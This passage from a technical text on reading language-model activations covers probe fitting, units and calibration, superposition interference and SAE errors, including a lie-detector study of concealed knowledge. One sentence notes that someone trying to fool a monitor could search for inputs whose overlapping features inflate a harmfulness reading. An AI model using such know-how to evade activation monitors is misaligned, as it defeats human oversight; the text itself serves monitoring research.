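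A readout's accuracy can depend heavily on which token it reads. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, gave models multiple-choice questions with instructions to conceal knowledge of the answers. The readout projected each option's activations onto a direction fitted as the average difference between correct and incorrect options, and took the highest-scoring option as the one the model recognised. On Google's gemma-2-9b, it identified the correct option 85% of the time when it read the option's last token, 79% when it averaged over the option's tokens and 53% when it read only the first, compared with 25% for guessing. The signal was near its lowest in the early layers, peaked at layer 24 of 43 and weakened towards the output.

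Picking the best of 43 layers on the same questions that produce the headline result would inflate that result. Dingeto therefore chose the layer by cross-validation, which tests each direction only on questions that were not used to fit it.

### Fitting the direction

The simplest fit is the difference of means already described, here written $\mu_1 - \mu_0$. Logistic regression instead chooses a probe's $w$ and $b$ to minimise

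$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the label of example $i$ (1 or 0) and $p_i$ is the probe's output for it. With thousands of coordinates and a few hundred examples, some direction will usually separate the training data perfectly. Without the penalty $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$, training could then lengthen $w$ forever and push every $p_i$ towards 0 or 1. The size of a logistic probe's raw score therefore depends partly on a setting that the researcher picked.

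Ridge regression suits labels that already come in degrees. It minimises

$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot h_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

and, once the activations (the rows of $H$) and the labels have had their averages subtracted, the solution is $w = (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1} H^\top y$. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, had models answer each question 50 times and used the share of correct answers as a label. A question that a model gets right 30 times out of 50 then counts as 0.6, where a yes-or-no label would have thrown the difference away.

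These methods can give different directions. Suppose that harmfulness $c$ moves only the first of two coordinates, while the formality of the text, $n$, moves both equally, so that $h = (c+n,\ n)$. If the two classes are equally formal on average, the difference of means points along $(1, 0)$ and reads $c + n$. Logistic regression tends towards $(1, -1)$, which reads exactly $c$, even though the second coordinate alone contains no information about harm. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the first direction a pattern, the way activations move when the concept changes, and the second a filter, the direction from which the concept is easiest to read. The filter reads better here as long as formality keeps moving both coordinates together. On new texts where it doesn't, subtracting the second coordinate will introduce a new error.

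*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) places both in one family,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of activations within each class. A $\lambda$ near zero gives the filter, and a very large one gives the plain difference of means.

How much the difference-of-means direction differs from the logistic one depends on the model and the property. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, to compare directions fitted to the same Llama-3.1-8B data. The similarity between these two, averaged over layers and ignoring sign, was only 0.07, although both separated the classes cleanly. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the similarity was at least 0.98 for compassion,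 and 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model whose honest and dishonest examples overlapped more. Mishra and colleagues found that a difference-of-means probe was as accurate as their logistic one.

Equally accurate directions can rank the cases within each class differently, so the team should fit both a difference of means and logistic weights, then compare how they rank intermediate cases. If the team has few examples, the difference of means is probably the safer default. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) fitted directions separately to two halves of the topics. The two directions agreed more closely for differences of means than for logistic weights in all eight comparisons. In the clearest English case, agreement was 0.79 for differences of means and 0.33 for logistic weights. The layers were chosen to suit the difference of means, though,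 so the gap may be overstated.

After fitting, the team projects the activation at each token, $r_t = \phi \cdot h_t$, and usually averages the projections over the text. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) averages the activations before projecting, which gives the same result because the projection of an average is the average of the projections. Averaging dilutes high readings that occur at only a few tokens. If ten tokens of a 200-token message score 8 and the rest score 0, the message scores 0.4. Taking the highest token score avoids this but favours long texts, which have more chances to produce an extreme value.

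### Why raw size has no unit

Consider a ReLU neuron with one input, an input weight of 2, a bias of −1 and an output weight of 3. On an input of 2 its activation is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, and it passes on 3 × 3 = 9. Now multiply the input weight and bias by 10 and divide the output weight by 10. The activation becomes 20 × 2 − 10 = 30, and the neuron passes on 30 × 0.3 = 9, exactly as before. This works for any input and any positive $c$, because

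$$\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z).$$

*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) points out that every hidden unit can have its own scaling factor $c$, so each ReLU network computes the same function as infinitely many others with different activations. The network's behaviour therefore can't determine whether a unit's activation should be 3 or 30.

Not every architecture allows this exact change. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, doesn't satisfy the equation, so rescaling a GELU neuron changes the function, as *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) notes. Many recent language models use SwiGLU layers instead:

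$$W_2\,\big[\,\mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\,\big].$$

Here Swish is another smooth function, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Because $W_{\text{up}}\,x$ enters the formula only as a factor in this product, scaling a row of $W_{\text{up}}$ by $c$ and the matching column of $W_2$ by $1/c$ leaves the output unchanged.

The scale of the residual stream is also arbitrary in models that use RMSNorm, a step that divides the vector by its length before a layer reads it. Doubling the starting vectors and everything the layers add to the stream would double every projection. The model's outputs would stay the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, because RMSNorm would remove the factor of two wherever the model reads the stream.

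Such changes happen in practice. Kim (2026) notes in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that compression tools move scale from activations into neighbouring weights before rounding a model's numbers, so two copies of one model can give different raw readings. Kim tested the effect on another common measurement, gradient size, which engineers use to decide which attention heads to remove. Rescaling the heads of ELECTRA, an older language model, left its predictions unchanged but altered the ranking of its heads. The two rankings differed on four of the 22 heads to remove, and the resulting models scored 50.92% and 94.84% on the same task.

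This rules out many comparisons across neurons, layers and models. A neuron at 6 is not more active than another neuron at 2 in any sense that affects what the network computes. A projection that grows from 4 at layer 10 to 12 at layer 20 doesn't show that the property has become stronger, and a reading of 12 in one model can't be compared with a reading of 4 in another. Readings on different inputs can still be compared if the weights and the readout stay fixed. For example, a ReLU neuron that reads 6 on one text and 3 on another would read 60 and 30 after rescaling by ten, so the ratio would still be two to one. This is a ratio of activations, however, and doesn't by itself establish a ratio between amounts of anything they represent.

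SAE latents have no natural unit either. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) reports that the latents at one layer of Gemma-3-27B had a median value of 518 when active. Each latent outputs exactly zero until its input passes a learned threshold, so a zero shows only that the input fell short. Once the input passes, the output jumps to at least the threshold value.

### Units that survive rescaling

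The team can get rid of the arbitrary factor by comparing each reading with readings on a fixed set of reference texts. If these have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the standardised reading is

$$z = \frac{r - m}{s}.$$

With a mean of $m = 40$ and a standard deviation of $s = 5$, a raw reading of 52 is 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying every activation by ten changes the mean, standard deviation and reading to 400, 50 and 520, but the reading is still 2.4 standard deviations above the mean.

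| Unit | Unaffected by | Still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | Any change of unit or zero point | The reference texts, and a few extreme values among them |
| Percentile among reference texts | Any change that keeps the order | The reference texts; it also says nothing about how far a reading lies beyond the highest of them |
| Calibrated probability | Any change that keeps the order, if the team refits the calibration | The labelled examples and how common the property is among them |
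| Multiples of the stream's average length | A rescaling of the whole residual stream | The layer, and any very large coordinates |

Sofroniew and colleagues highlight tokens whose readings are above the 90th percentile for a large collection of documents. They give steering strength relative to the average length of the residual stream at the layer where they steer.

A reading of 2.4 standard deviations in each of two models means that the text is about equally unusual for both, relative to the same reference texts, but not that both models represent the same amount of harm. The reading also depends on the choice of reference texts. If they are all recipes, even a mildly rude email may be extremely unusual by comparison.

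### A few very large coordinates

In many language models, a few residual stream coordinates take enormous values on some tokens. Models use these values, called massive activations, to direct attention, but they can badly distort a projection.

Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and is unrelated to harmfulness, while another has a standard deviation of 1 and is higher by 4 on harmful requests. The team averages 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. By chance alone, the two averages of the large coordinate typically differ by about $100\sqrt{2/100} \approx 14$. The fitted direction is then proportional to $(14, 4)$, or about $(0.96, 0.27)$ at length 1. On new requests, harmful ones read only 1.1 higher on average than harmless ones, while the irrelevant coordinate adds noise with a standard deviation of 96. If the team first divides each coordinate by its standard deviation,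 the averages differ by 0.14 and 4, the direction is almost entirely the useful coordinate, and the gap is about 4 with noise of about 1.

Dingeto ran into this problem with Gemma-3. The raw readout picked the answer that the model recognised with a balanced accuracy of 0.389. Subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation raised the same method's score to 0.735. The raw score fell within the range of 0.28 to 0.40 found on questions that the models could not answer. Someone who saw only that score might have concluded that Gemma-3 lacked the answers, when the readout had failed to detect them.

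Standardising each coordinate separately works because the large values are concentrated in a few coordinates. A rotated copy of the model would behave identically, but its large values would be spread over many coordinates, so standardising would help much less. Removing the largest principal component is more robust to rotation, because the component rotates with the activations.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied how this component affects SAEs. In the middle layers of ten language models, the largest component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the largest component. Because that remaining variance was only about 0.11% of the total, missing a third of it lowered the overall score by only about 0.04 percentage points.

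The largest component also distorted the search for important latents. An SAE that limits only how many latents are active can build this component from many different combinations of latents, and each training run produced a different one. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no counterpart in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random. In the affected models, between 4% and 39.5% of the top latents recurred across runs. When Delisle and Tan removed the component before training and added it back to the SAE's output, that share rose to between 73% and 99.5%.

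Simpler remedies work in some models. Ignoring the first token cut the largest component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share remained at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. For a set of published Qwen SAEs, dropping the activations with extreme lengths, about 0.8% of them, brought the total and remaining error close together. Before interpreting any readings, a team can check for this problem by computing how much of their variance comes from each coordinate.

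### Order and zero point

A reading can rank cases correctly even when its zero is in the wrong place. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and half contained a single change that made them wrong. The model answered yes every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

The researchers then measured how well the margin between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the cases. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen valid conclusion gets a higher value than a randomly chosen invalid one. The margin's AUC was 0.887, where 0.5 is chance. A linear probe on layer 18 did better, at 0.964, with the probe fitted and the layer chosen using only proofs of other structures. Most of the information the probe could extract was therefore already in the model's output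 scores. The model answers "yes" whenever the margin is positive, and the margin was positive in all 1,200 cases, so it answered "yes" every time. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

Moving only the cut-off, from 0 to about 2.9 (a value fitted on other proof structures), raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Calling the upper half of the margins "yes" did equally well, but this requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid. Adding four worked examples to the prompt brought the average margin to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero and accuracy to 82%. The new margins still ranked the cases much as before (a rank correlation of 0.79).

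The offset depends on the prompt as well as the model. A cut-off fitted to one wording gave accuracies of 0.77 to 0.83 on wordings with similar offsets, but only 0.63 to 0.75 where the offsets differed by two standard deviations. The ranking of cases usually carries over between prompts much better than the cut-off does, but not always. When Villuri and colleagues replaced yes and no with arbitrary letters, the 4B model's AUC fell to 0.03 in one arrangement, which means the ranking was almost completely reversed and moving the cut-off could not correct it.

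AUC depends only on the order of the readings, so it stays the same if someone adds 100 to all of them or takes their logarithms. A high AUC is therefore no evidence that zero, or any other value, means what it appears to mean. The team has to justify its choice of zero point separately, whether it uses the average on neutral requests, the midpoint between the two class averages or a fitted cut-off. It also has to re-estimate that point whenever the prompt changes.

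### Calibration

Mishra and colleagues found that the raw scores of their medical probes were severely miscalibrated, so a probe's output of 0.9 may not mean a 90% probability. To calibrate a probe, researchers compare its scores with outcomes on labelled cases held out from its training. In the invented example below, the team sorts 500 labelled, held-out requests into five equal groups by the probe's output, counts the harmful ones in each group, fits two corrections and checks them on another 500 requests.

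| Probe's output | Harmful, calibration set | Isotonic correction | Platt correction | Harmful, fresh set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 of 100 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 3 of 100 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 100 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 8 of 100 |
| 0.5 | 8 of 100 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 11 of 100 |
| 0.7 | 30 of 100 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 27 of 100 |
| 0.9 | 60 of 100 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 64 of 100 |

The probe ranks requests fairly well and exaggerates badly. Isotonic regression keeps the observed shares but doesn't allow them to fall as the output rises, so it merges the second and third groups, where 18 of 200 requests were harmful. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) applies it to the log-odds of the score,

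$$p_{\text{cal}} = \sigma\!\left(a \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right),$$

so that a score which is already calibrated passes through unchanged with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. The table uses $a = 1$ and $b = -2$. An output of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.2, which become 0.2, or a probability of 0.55. The whole correction is thus a shift of the zero point, like the one that rescued the 0.6B model.

The expected calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and the observed share, weighted by the size of each group. On the fresh requests, it is 0.27 for the raw outputs and 0.02 after isotonic regression. Measuring it on the calibration set itself would understate the error, especially for isotonic regression, which can fit noise in a small sample. On mathematical questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that 50 labelled examples were enough to substantially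 reduce the error in models' answer probabilities. The fitted corrections worked better on some other datasets and models than on others.

An estimator can also have a low calibration error without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Subramani and colleagues point out that if a model is right half the time, an estimator that always outputs 0.5 has a calibration error of zero. An evaluation that uses calibration error therefore also needs a measure of ranking, such as AUC.

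### What a larger value may mean

After calibration, a score of 0.6 means that about 60 of 100 requests with that score are harmful. It doesn't measure how harmful each request is, so a request at 0.6 isn't necessarily more harmful than one at 0.3. For example, a rude joke can be certain to break a rule but do almost no damage.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* makes a related distinction about features in general. For gradable properties such as loudness or redness, a larger activation may track how much of the property is present. "More" makes little sense for an entity such as the Golden Gate Bridge, so a larger activation is better understood as how strongly the text points to the bridge or makes it prominent.

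Confidence can be divided into several quantities. In the base Qwen2.5-7B model, Miao and Ungar found one direction that tracked how often the model was right and another that tracked how confident it said it was. The two directions were almost perpendicular (cosine similarity below 0.04). *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also reports that activations predicted two measures, stated confidence and confidence calibrated from the output probabilities, largely independently of each other. Researchers who label a reading "confidence" should therefore say which outside measure they fitted it to.

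Some researchers treat the magnitude of activations alone as a measure of a model's confidence. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) kept only the plus or minus sign of each coordinate in the final activation and set every magnitude to 1. The four models tested kept 56% to 94% of their accuracy at placing the right token among their top five. The paper concludes that signs carry content and magnitudes carry confidence. The experiment supports the claim about signs, but showing that magnitudes carry confidence would require comparing them directly with how often the model is right.

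Sofroniew and colleagues came closer to testing degree. They wrote a prompt in which a user claims to have taken some number of milligrams of Tylenol for back pain, varied only the number, and measured the emotion directions just before the model's reply. Anthropic reports that the reading for "afraid" rose, and the reading for "calm" fell, as the dose became dangerous. Because the wording is nearly constant, alarming vocabulary alone can't explain the readings. But a larger dose is also more certain to be dangerous and more striking to mention, and the test does not separate these from how dangerous the dose is.

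The safety team could separate them with requests to write an invoice for money that nobody owes. It would vary three things independently:

- the amount, from $20 to $200,000;
- the evidence of dishonesty, from an open plan to cheat someone to a clearly described staff training exercise, with ambiguous cases between them;
- the prominence, with the request either standing alone or taking up one sentence of a long email about an office party.

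To measure the model's own confidence, the team would ask it 50 times whether each request is dishonest and record the share $q$ of yes answers. With $A$ for the amount in dollars and $s$ for the share of the text that concerns the invoice, it could then fit

$$z = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log_{10} A + \beta_2\, q + \beta_3\, s + \text{error}.$$

Suppose $\beta_1 = 0.1$ and $\beta_2 = 2$. Raising the amount ten-thousandfold adds only 0.4 standard deviations to the reading, while going from certainly honest to certainly dishonest adds 2. The reading would then mostly measure confidence, so calling it "severity" would be wrong. A large $\beta_3$ would suggest that the reading tracks prominence. However, a reading averaged over tokens will track prominence to some extent through dilution alone, so the team should repeat the test at a single fixed token.

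The direction might respond only to large numbers, so the experiment needs honest invoices for the same amounts as a control. The amount might matter only when the request looks dishonest, as it would if the model represented something like expected damage. Adding a term for the product of $q$ and $\log_{10} A$ would show whether it does.

### When to call a reading ordinal, interval or ratio

The team can call its reading an ordinal measure of severity only if it shows that the reading rises with severity on requests not used in the fitting, with confidence and prominence held fixed. Comparisons between neighbouring levels matter most, because a reading can have an AUC of 0.95 between $20 and $200,000 and an AUC of 0.5 between $2,000 and $20,000, where it would not order the requests at all. If the team knows only how the reading relates to harmful and harmless labels overall, it can defend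 the claim that harm is more likely when the reading is higher, but not that the reading measures severity.

An interval claim also requires equal steps in severity to produce equal steps in the reading. Checking this requires an outside quantity with its own units, and the choice of that quantity is part of the claim. A reading that rises by the same amount from $20 to $200 as from $200 to $2,000 is evenly spaced in the logarithm of dollars but not in dollars. The team can fit a line to some of the levels and check whether it predicts the average reading at the others. Miao and Ungar's ridge probe correlated at 0.80 with the share of correct answers, which is good evidence of order but weaker evidence of equal steps, because a gently curved relation can produce the same correlation. If the relation is curved, the team can fit the curve and report the severity it predicts, in log-dollars,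 within the range it tested.

For a ratio scale, the reading must also be zero when the property is absent, across a wide variety of inputs, and must double when the property doubles. Very few internal readings come close to meeting these conditions. Zero standard deviations is the average of the reference texts, a zero margin is a tie between two answers, and an SAE latent may be zero because its pre-activation fell just below the threshold. A calibrated probability does have a true zero, but a reading of 0.6 rather than 0.3 means that a request is twice as likely to be harmful, not that it is twice as harmful.

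## How much error overlapping features put into a reading

Even if the safety team has found the right direction and calibrated it well, the other features in the activation will still add error to its readings. The overlaps in a large model can be much smaller than in the clock-face example, but many more features can be active at once, and their small errors add up.

### Signal, interference and noise

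Suppose that an activation is a sum of feature values times unit directions, plus a remainder:

$$h = \sum_j x_j \phi_j + \xi.$$

Here $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$, which is zero when the feature is absent, and $\xi$ is everything the sum leaves out. Since $\phi_i \cdot \phi_i = 1$, projecting $h$ onto $\phi_i$ gives

$$r_i = \underbrace{x_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} x_j\, (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)}_{\text{interference}} + \underbrace{\phi_i \cdot \xi}_{\text{noise}}.$$

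The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits a reading into the same three parts. "Noise" is slightly misleading here, because running the model on the same text again doesn't average out $\xi$ or the interference.

The size of the interference depends on the overlaps $\phi_i \cdot \phi_j$. The simplest assumption is that the directions are random. The squares of a unit vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so in a random direction each averages $1/d$, and the same holds for the squared overlap with any fixed direction. Overlaps are positive as often as negative, so they average zero. If $k$ other features are active, the variances add up:

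$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j \neq i} x_j^2 = \frac{k}{d} \quad \text{when every } x_j = 1,$$

and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k/d}$.

With $d = 4{,}096$, a single overlap is typically about 1/64, or 0.016. Fifty active features give an error in the reading with a standard deviation of 0.11, and 200 give 0.22. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) derive the exact variance for random vectors whose lengths also vary a little in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*. For an active feature, the variance is $(k+1)/d$, where $k$ is the number of active features. This raises the standard deviation for 50 features only from 0.110 to 0.112.

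The formula adds up the squares of the feature sizes, so one feature of size 10 contributes as much variance as 100 features of size 1. A few strong features can add more error than many weak ones, and massive activations are an extreme case. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds its own variance, raising the total error for 50 features from 0.11 to 0.15.

Nobody knows how many features are active in a language model at a given token. Many SAEs keep 32 to 150 latents, but whoever trains the SAE chooses that number, so it isn't a count of the model's features. The team can get a rough upper estimate of the combined error by measuring how much the readings vary across texts that clearly lack the property.

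### Which differences a reading can resolve

Suppose the team compares two texts that share none of their other active features. Each reading has its own interference, so the difference between the readings has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2k/d}$. That is 0.16 for 50 features and 0.31 for 200. If the team assumes the errors are normally distributed, it can calculate the chance that the text with more of the property also gets the higher reading.

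| True difference | Right order, 50 active features | Right order, 200 active features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 74% | 63% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 1 | Almost always | 99.9% |

Even with 200 active features, one reading is usually enough to show whether a full-strength feature is present, but finer grades are much harder to tell apart. A difference of 1 equals the typical size of the other active features, so if harmfulness at its strongest is only half that size, its whole range is only 0.5.

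Comparisons between matched texts are much more reliable. If two texts share 45 of their 50 other features, the interference from those 45 is the same in both and cancels. Each text has five other features left, so the standard deviation of the difference falls to $\sqrt{10/4096} \approx 0.05$, and the team ranks the two texts correctly about 98% of the time even when the true difference is only 0.1.

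Averaging over texts also reduces the error, but only if the other features vary from text to text. The average reading over 100 unrelated texts with 50 active features each has an error of about 0.011. But a hundred contracts all contain legal language. If the legal direction overlaps the harmfulness direction by 0.03, the reading for every contract is 0.03 too high, and so is the average.

### One chosen reading and a guarantee for every feature

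The figures so far are for one direction that the team chose in advance. With 50 active features, the interference in a reading of that direction stays below 0.28 in 99% of cases. Someone who reads a whole dictionary of features at once needs a stronger guarantee, because each of a million readings could have a large error.

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, derives such a guarantee from a bound on one reading. For random directions and feature values of at most 1, the chance that interference reaches $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2k}$. The chance that it does so for at least one of $m$ features is at most $m$ times as large. Requiring that total to be no more than $\delta$ and solving for $d$ gives, without noise,

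$$d \geq \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}.$$

For a million features and a 1% failure rate, the logarithm is about 19.1. With 50 active features and 4,096 dimensions, the guaranteed error is then

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 50 \times 19.1}{4096}} \approx 0.68.$$

This is too large for a single cut-off to separate all the active features, which have size 1, from all the absent ones. Separating them would require an error below 0.5, which the bound guarantees only when at most 26 features are active.

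The bound is sufficient but not necessary, so the typical outcome is better than 0.68 suggests. With 50 active features, the normal approximation predicts that about three of a million absent features will read above 0.5. With 200, it predicts about 12,000, or roughly 60 false readings for every real one. An activation can therefore give a usable reading of one chosen feature even when false readings would swamp a list of all the features that appear to be present.

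Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask for more. They require the error to stay below $\varepsilon$ for every feature and for every possible combination of $k$ active ones. One way to achieve this is to keep every overlap below $\varepsilon/k$, since $k$ such overlaps can't add up to more than $\varepsilon$ even if they all have the same sign. Random directions meet this condition, with a failure chance of at most $\delta$, if

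$$d \geq \frac{2k^2}{\varepsilon^2}\left(2\ln m + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

The formula now squares the number of active features. By this formula, guaranteeing an error below 0.68 with 50 active features would take about 350,000 dimensions, and 4,096 dimensions guarantee an error below 0.5 with only three. A better arrangement of the features would not help much, because Garg and colleagues also prove that the required dimension grows at least as fast as $(k^2/\ln k)\ln(m/k)$.

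The two results are compatible. Vompa fixes the set of active features independently of their directions, so the set is unlikely to have unusually large overlaps with the direction being read. The worst-case bound must also cover the set with the largest overlaps. Among a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the 50 that overlap most with the harmfulness direction have an average overlap of about 0.064. A text that activated exactly those 50 would raise the reading by 3.2 with no harmfulness present. Ordinary text would hardly ever do this, but somebody trying to fool a monitor might search for inputs that come close.

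Nonlinear methods can avoid the squared dependence on $k$. Garg and colleagues recall a classical result that a dimension of order $k\ln(m/k)$ is enough if the decoder can search for a small set of features that together explain the activation. Vompa points out that an ordinary SAE doesn't do this, since its encoder computes all its latents in a single linear step and then applies a cut-off. Matching pursuit instead finds the strongest feature, subtracts it and repeats. When Vompa replaced activations in Qwen3-4B with SAE reconstructions, the model's prediction loss rose by 0.100 with the ordinary encoder and by 0.041 with matching pursuit. Vompa's own method, which corrects all the values together in several rounds, raised it by 0.098 after four rounds and 0.132 after sixteen. These figures measure how well the whole activation is preserved, so they are only indirect evidence about the accuracy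 of any one value.

### When the directions are not random

Networks learn their directions, and features of real text tend to occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage. The words served as known features with realistic correlations. Words that often occur together received overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" raised the reading for "Christmas", and it is usually a good guess that a passage with one also contains the other. The autoencoders did this most when they had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights.

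Interference of this kind helps on average but misleads in unusual cases. Suppose the "Christmas" direction overlaps "December" by 0.3 and "July" by −0.2. A text about Christmas in December gives a reading of 1.3, one about Christmas in July gives 0.8, and one about December alone gives 0.3. The reading still separates the Christmas texts from the other one, but the gap of 0.5 between the two Christmas texts comes entirely from the month. Prieto and colleagues note that interference is less aligned with the signal when features correlate differently in new texts than in the training texts.

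Correlation also breaks the square-root rule. Fifty overlaps of size 0.02 typically add up to about 0.14 if their signs are random, but if they are all positive they add up to 1, as much as the feature itself contributes.

The kind of filter that logistic regression finds can cancel a known overlap between features, as Garg and colleagues illustrate with "cat" and "happy", but doing so magnifies noise. With invented numbers, if the two features lie along $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, projecting onto $(1, -0.75)$ reads "cat" without any "happy", but the vector's length of 1.25 magnifies the noise by a quarter. When there are far more features than dimensions, one direction also can't cancel every other feature.

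The model may also remove some interference before later layers use a feature. Theory suggests that a network computing with overlapping features has to do this. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for this in six models. They pushed the residual stream in various directions at an early layer and measured how far the activations moved near the output. Small pushes had almost no effect. They then compared pushes along one candidate feature direction with pushes along mixtures of two, and summarised the result as an exponent $p$. If $p = 2$, only the total size of the push matters. If $p$ is higher, a mixture has to be larger than a single-direction push to have the same effect.

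Directions from contrasting prompts had a median $p$ of 2.30, compared with about 2 for random directions and principal components. This preference is mild, because at $p = 2.3$ an even mixture has to be only about 5% larger. The true effect could be stronger if these directions only roughly matched the model's features. In a toy network with known features, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from those features.

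Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim list other explanations, such as general robustness to small changes, or a tendency to move activations back towards a curved surface where they normally lie. If models do correct errors, part of the interference in an early-layer reading may never affect behaviour, even though it still makes the reading wrong about the feature's value.

### Shrinkage and thresholds in SAEs

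Reading an SAE latent can remove much of the small interference, because most latents output zero on most tokens. But training an SAE introduces errors of its own. The simplest is shrinkage, which follows from the penalty $\lambda \sum_i |z_i|$. Take one latent whose direction has length 1, and let the true value along it be $x$. The best value for the SAE to output minimises

$$(x - z)^2 + \lambda z,$$

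and setting the derivative to zero gives $z = x - \lambda/2$, or 0 if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, true values of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 become 0.8, 0.3 and 0. The difference between the two larger values survives, but their ratio rises from 2 to about 2.7.

Tibshirani described the effect in 1996 for the lasso, a regression method with the same penalty. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) credits Wright and Sharkey with identifying it in SAEs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures it directly by keeping the directions and the list of active latents fixed and searching for the values that best rebuild each activation. For an SAE trained with the penalty, the values rose by nearly a quarter on average, which closed 91% of its reconstruction gap. The average did not change for an SAE that keeps a fixed number of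 the largest values instead.

Wright and Sharkey proposed multiplying each latent by its own correction factor. In the simple example this can't fully work, because a factor of 1.25 restores 0.8 to 1 but turns 0.3 into 0.375 instead of 0.5. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) separates two jobs that the penalty had mixed up. One calculation decides whether a latent is active, another estimates its value, and the penalty applies only to the first:

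$$z_i = \begin{cases} \mathrm{ReLU}(u_i^{\text{mag}}) & \text{if } u_i^{\text{gate}} > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

*Jumping Ahead* (2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which instead use a learned threshold like the one described earlier and leave any value above it unchanged. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) compared several of these remedies and found that all of them reconstructed the activations more accurately at a given sparsity, and that keeping the largest values worked best.

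A threshold removes weak signals along with interference. In the earlier example with 50 active features, a threshold of 0.5 would block all but about three of a million false readings. It would also turn a real value of 0.49 into zero while leaving 0.51 unchanged. Average readings can then rank texts in the wrong order. If every token of one text has a true value of 0.45, the text's average reading is 0. Another text with 0.6 on one token in ten and zero elsewhere averages 0.06, although it contains far less of the property. A team that needs weak values should record the latent's input before the threshold and accept the interference.

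Most SAE latents can't go below zero, so the two ends of a scale, such as calm and afraid, usually need separate latents. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether one latent could cover both.

### Latents that stay silent

Absorption causes a larger error than either of these because it can reduce a strong value to zero. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of an "algebra" latent that activates in place of a "math" latent. A page of pure algebra may then get a lower "math" reading than an article that mentions a sum in passing.

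The missing value is often still in the SAE's output, under another latent. The team can recover it by projecting the reconstruction onto a direction $\phi$ that it fitted separately:

$$\phi \cdot \hat h = \sum_i z_i\, (\phi \cdot d_i).$$

In the red car example, the "red car" latent has a value of $\sqrt{2}$ and a dot product of $1/\sqrt{2}$ with "red". Multiplying them gives 1, the correct value for "red". If $\phi \cdot \hat h$ is well below $\phi \cdot h$, part of the value is missing from the SAE's reconstruction.

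Latents can fail to fire without such an obvious cause. Tian and colleagues collected texts that activated a latent, had a language model write ten similar ones, and defined the latent's sensitivity as the share of these that activated it too. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. Among 1,347 latents that scored well for interpretability in one of the largest SAEs, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. People rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from real activating examples, compared with 83% of actual activating examples.

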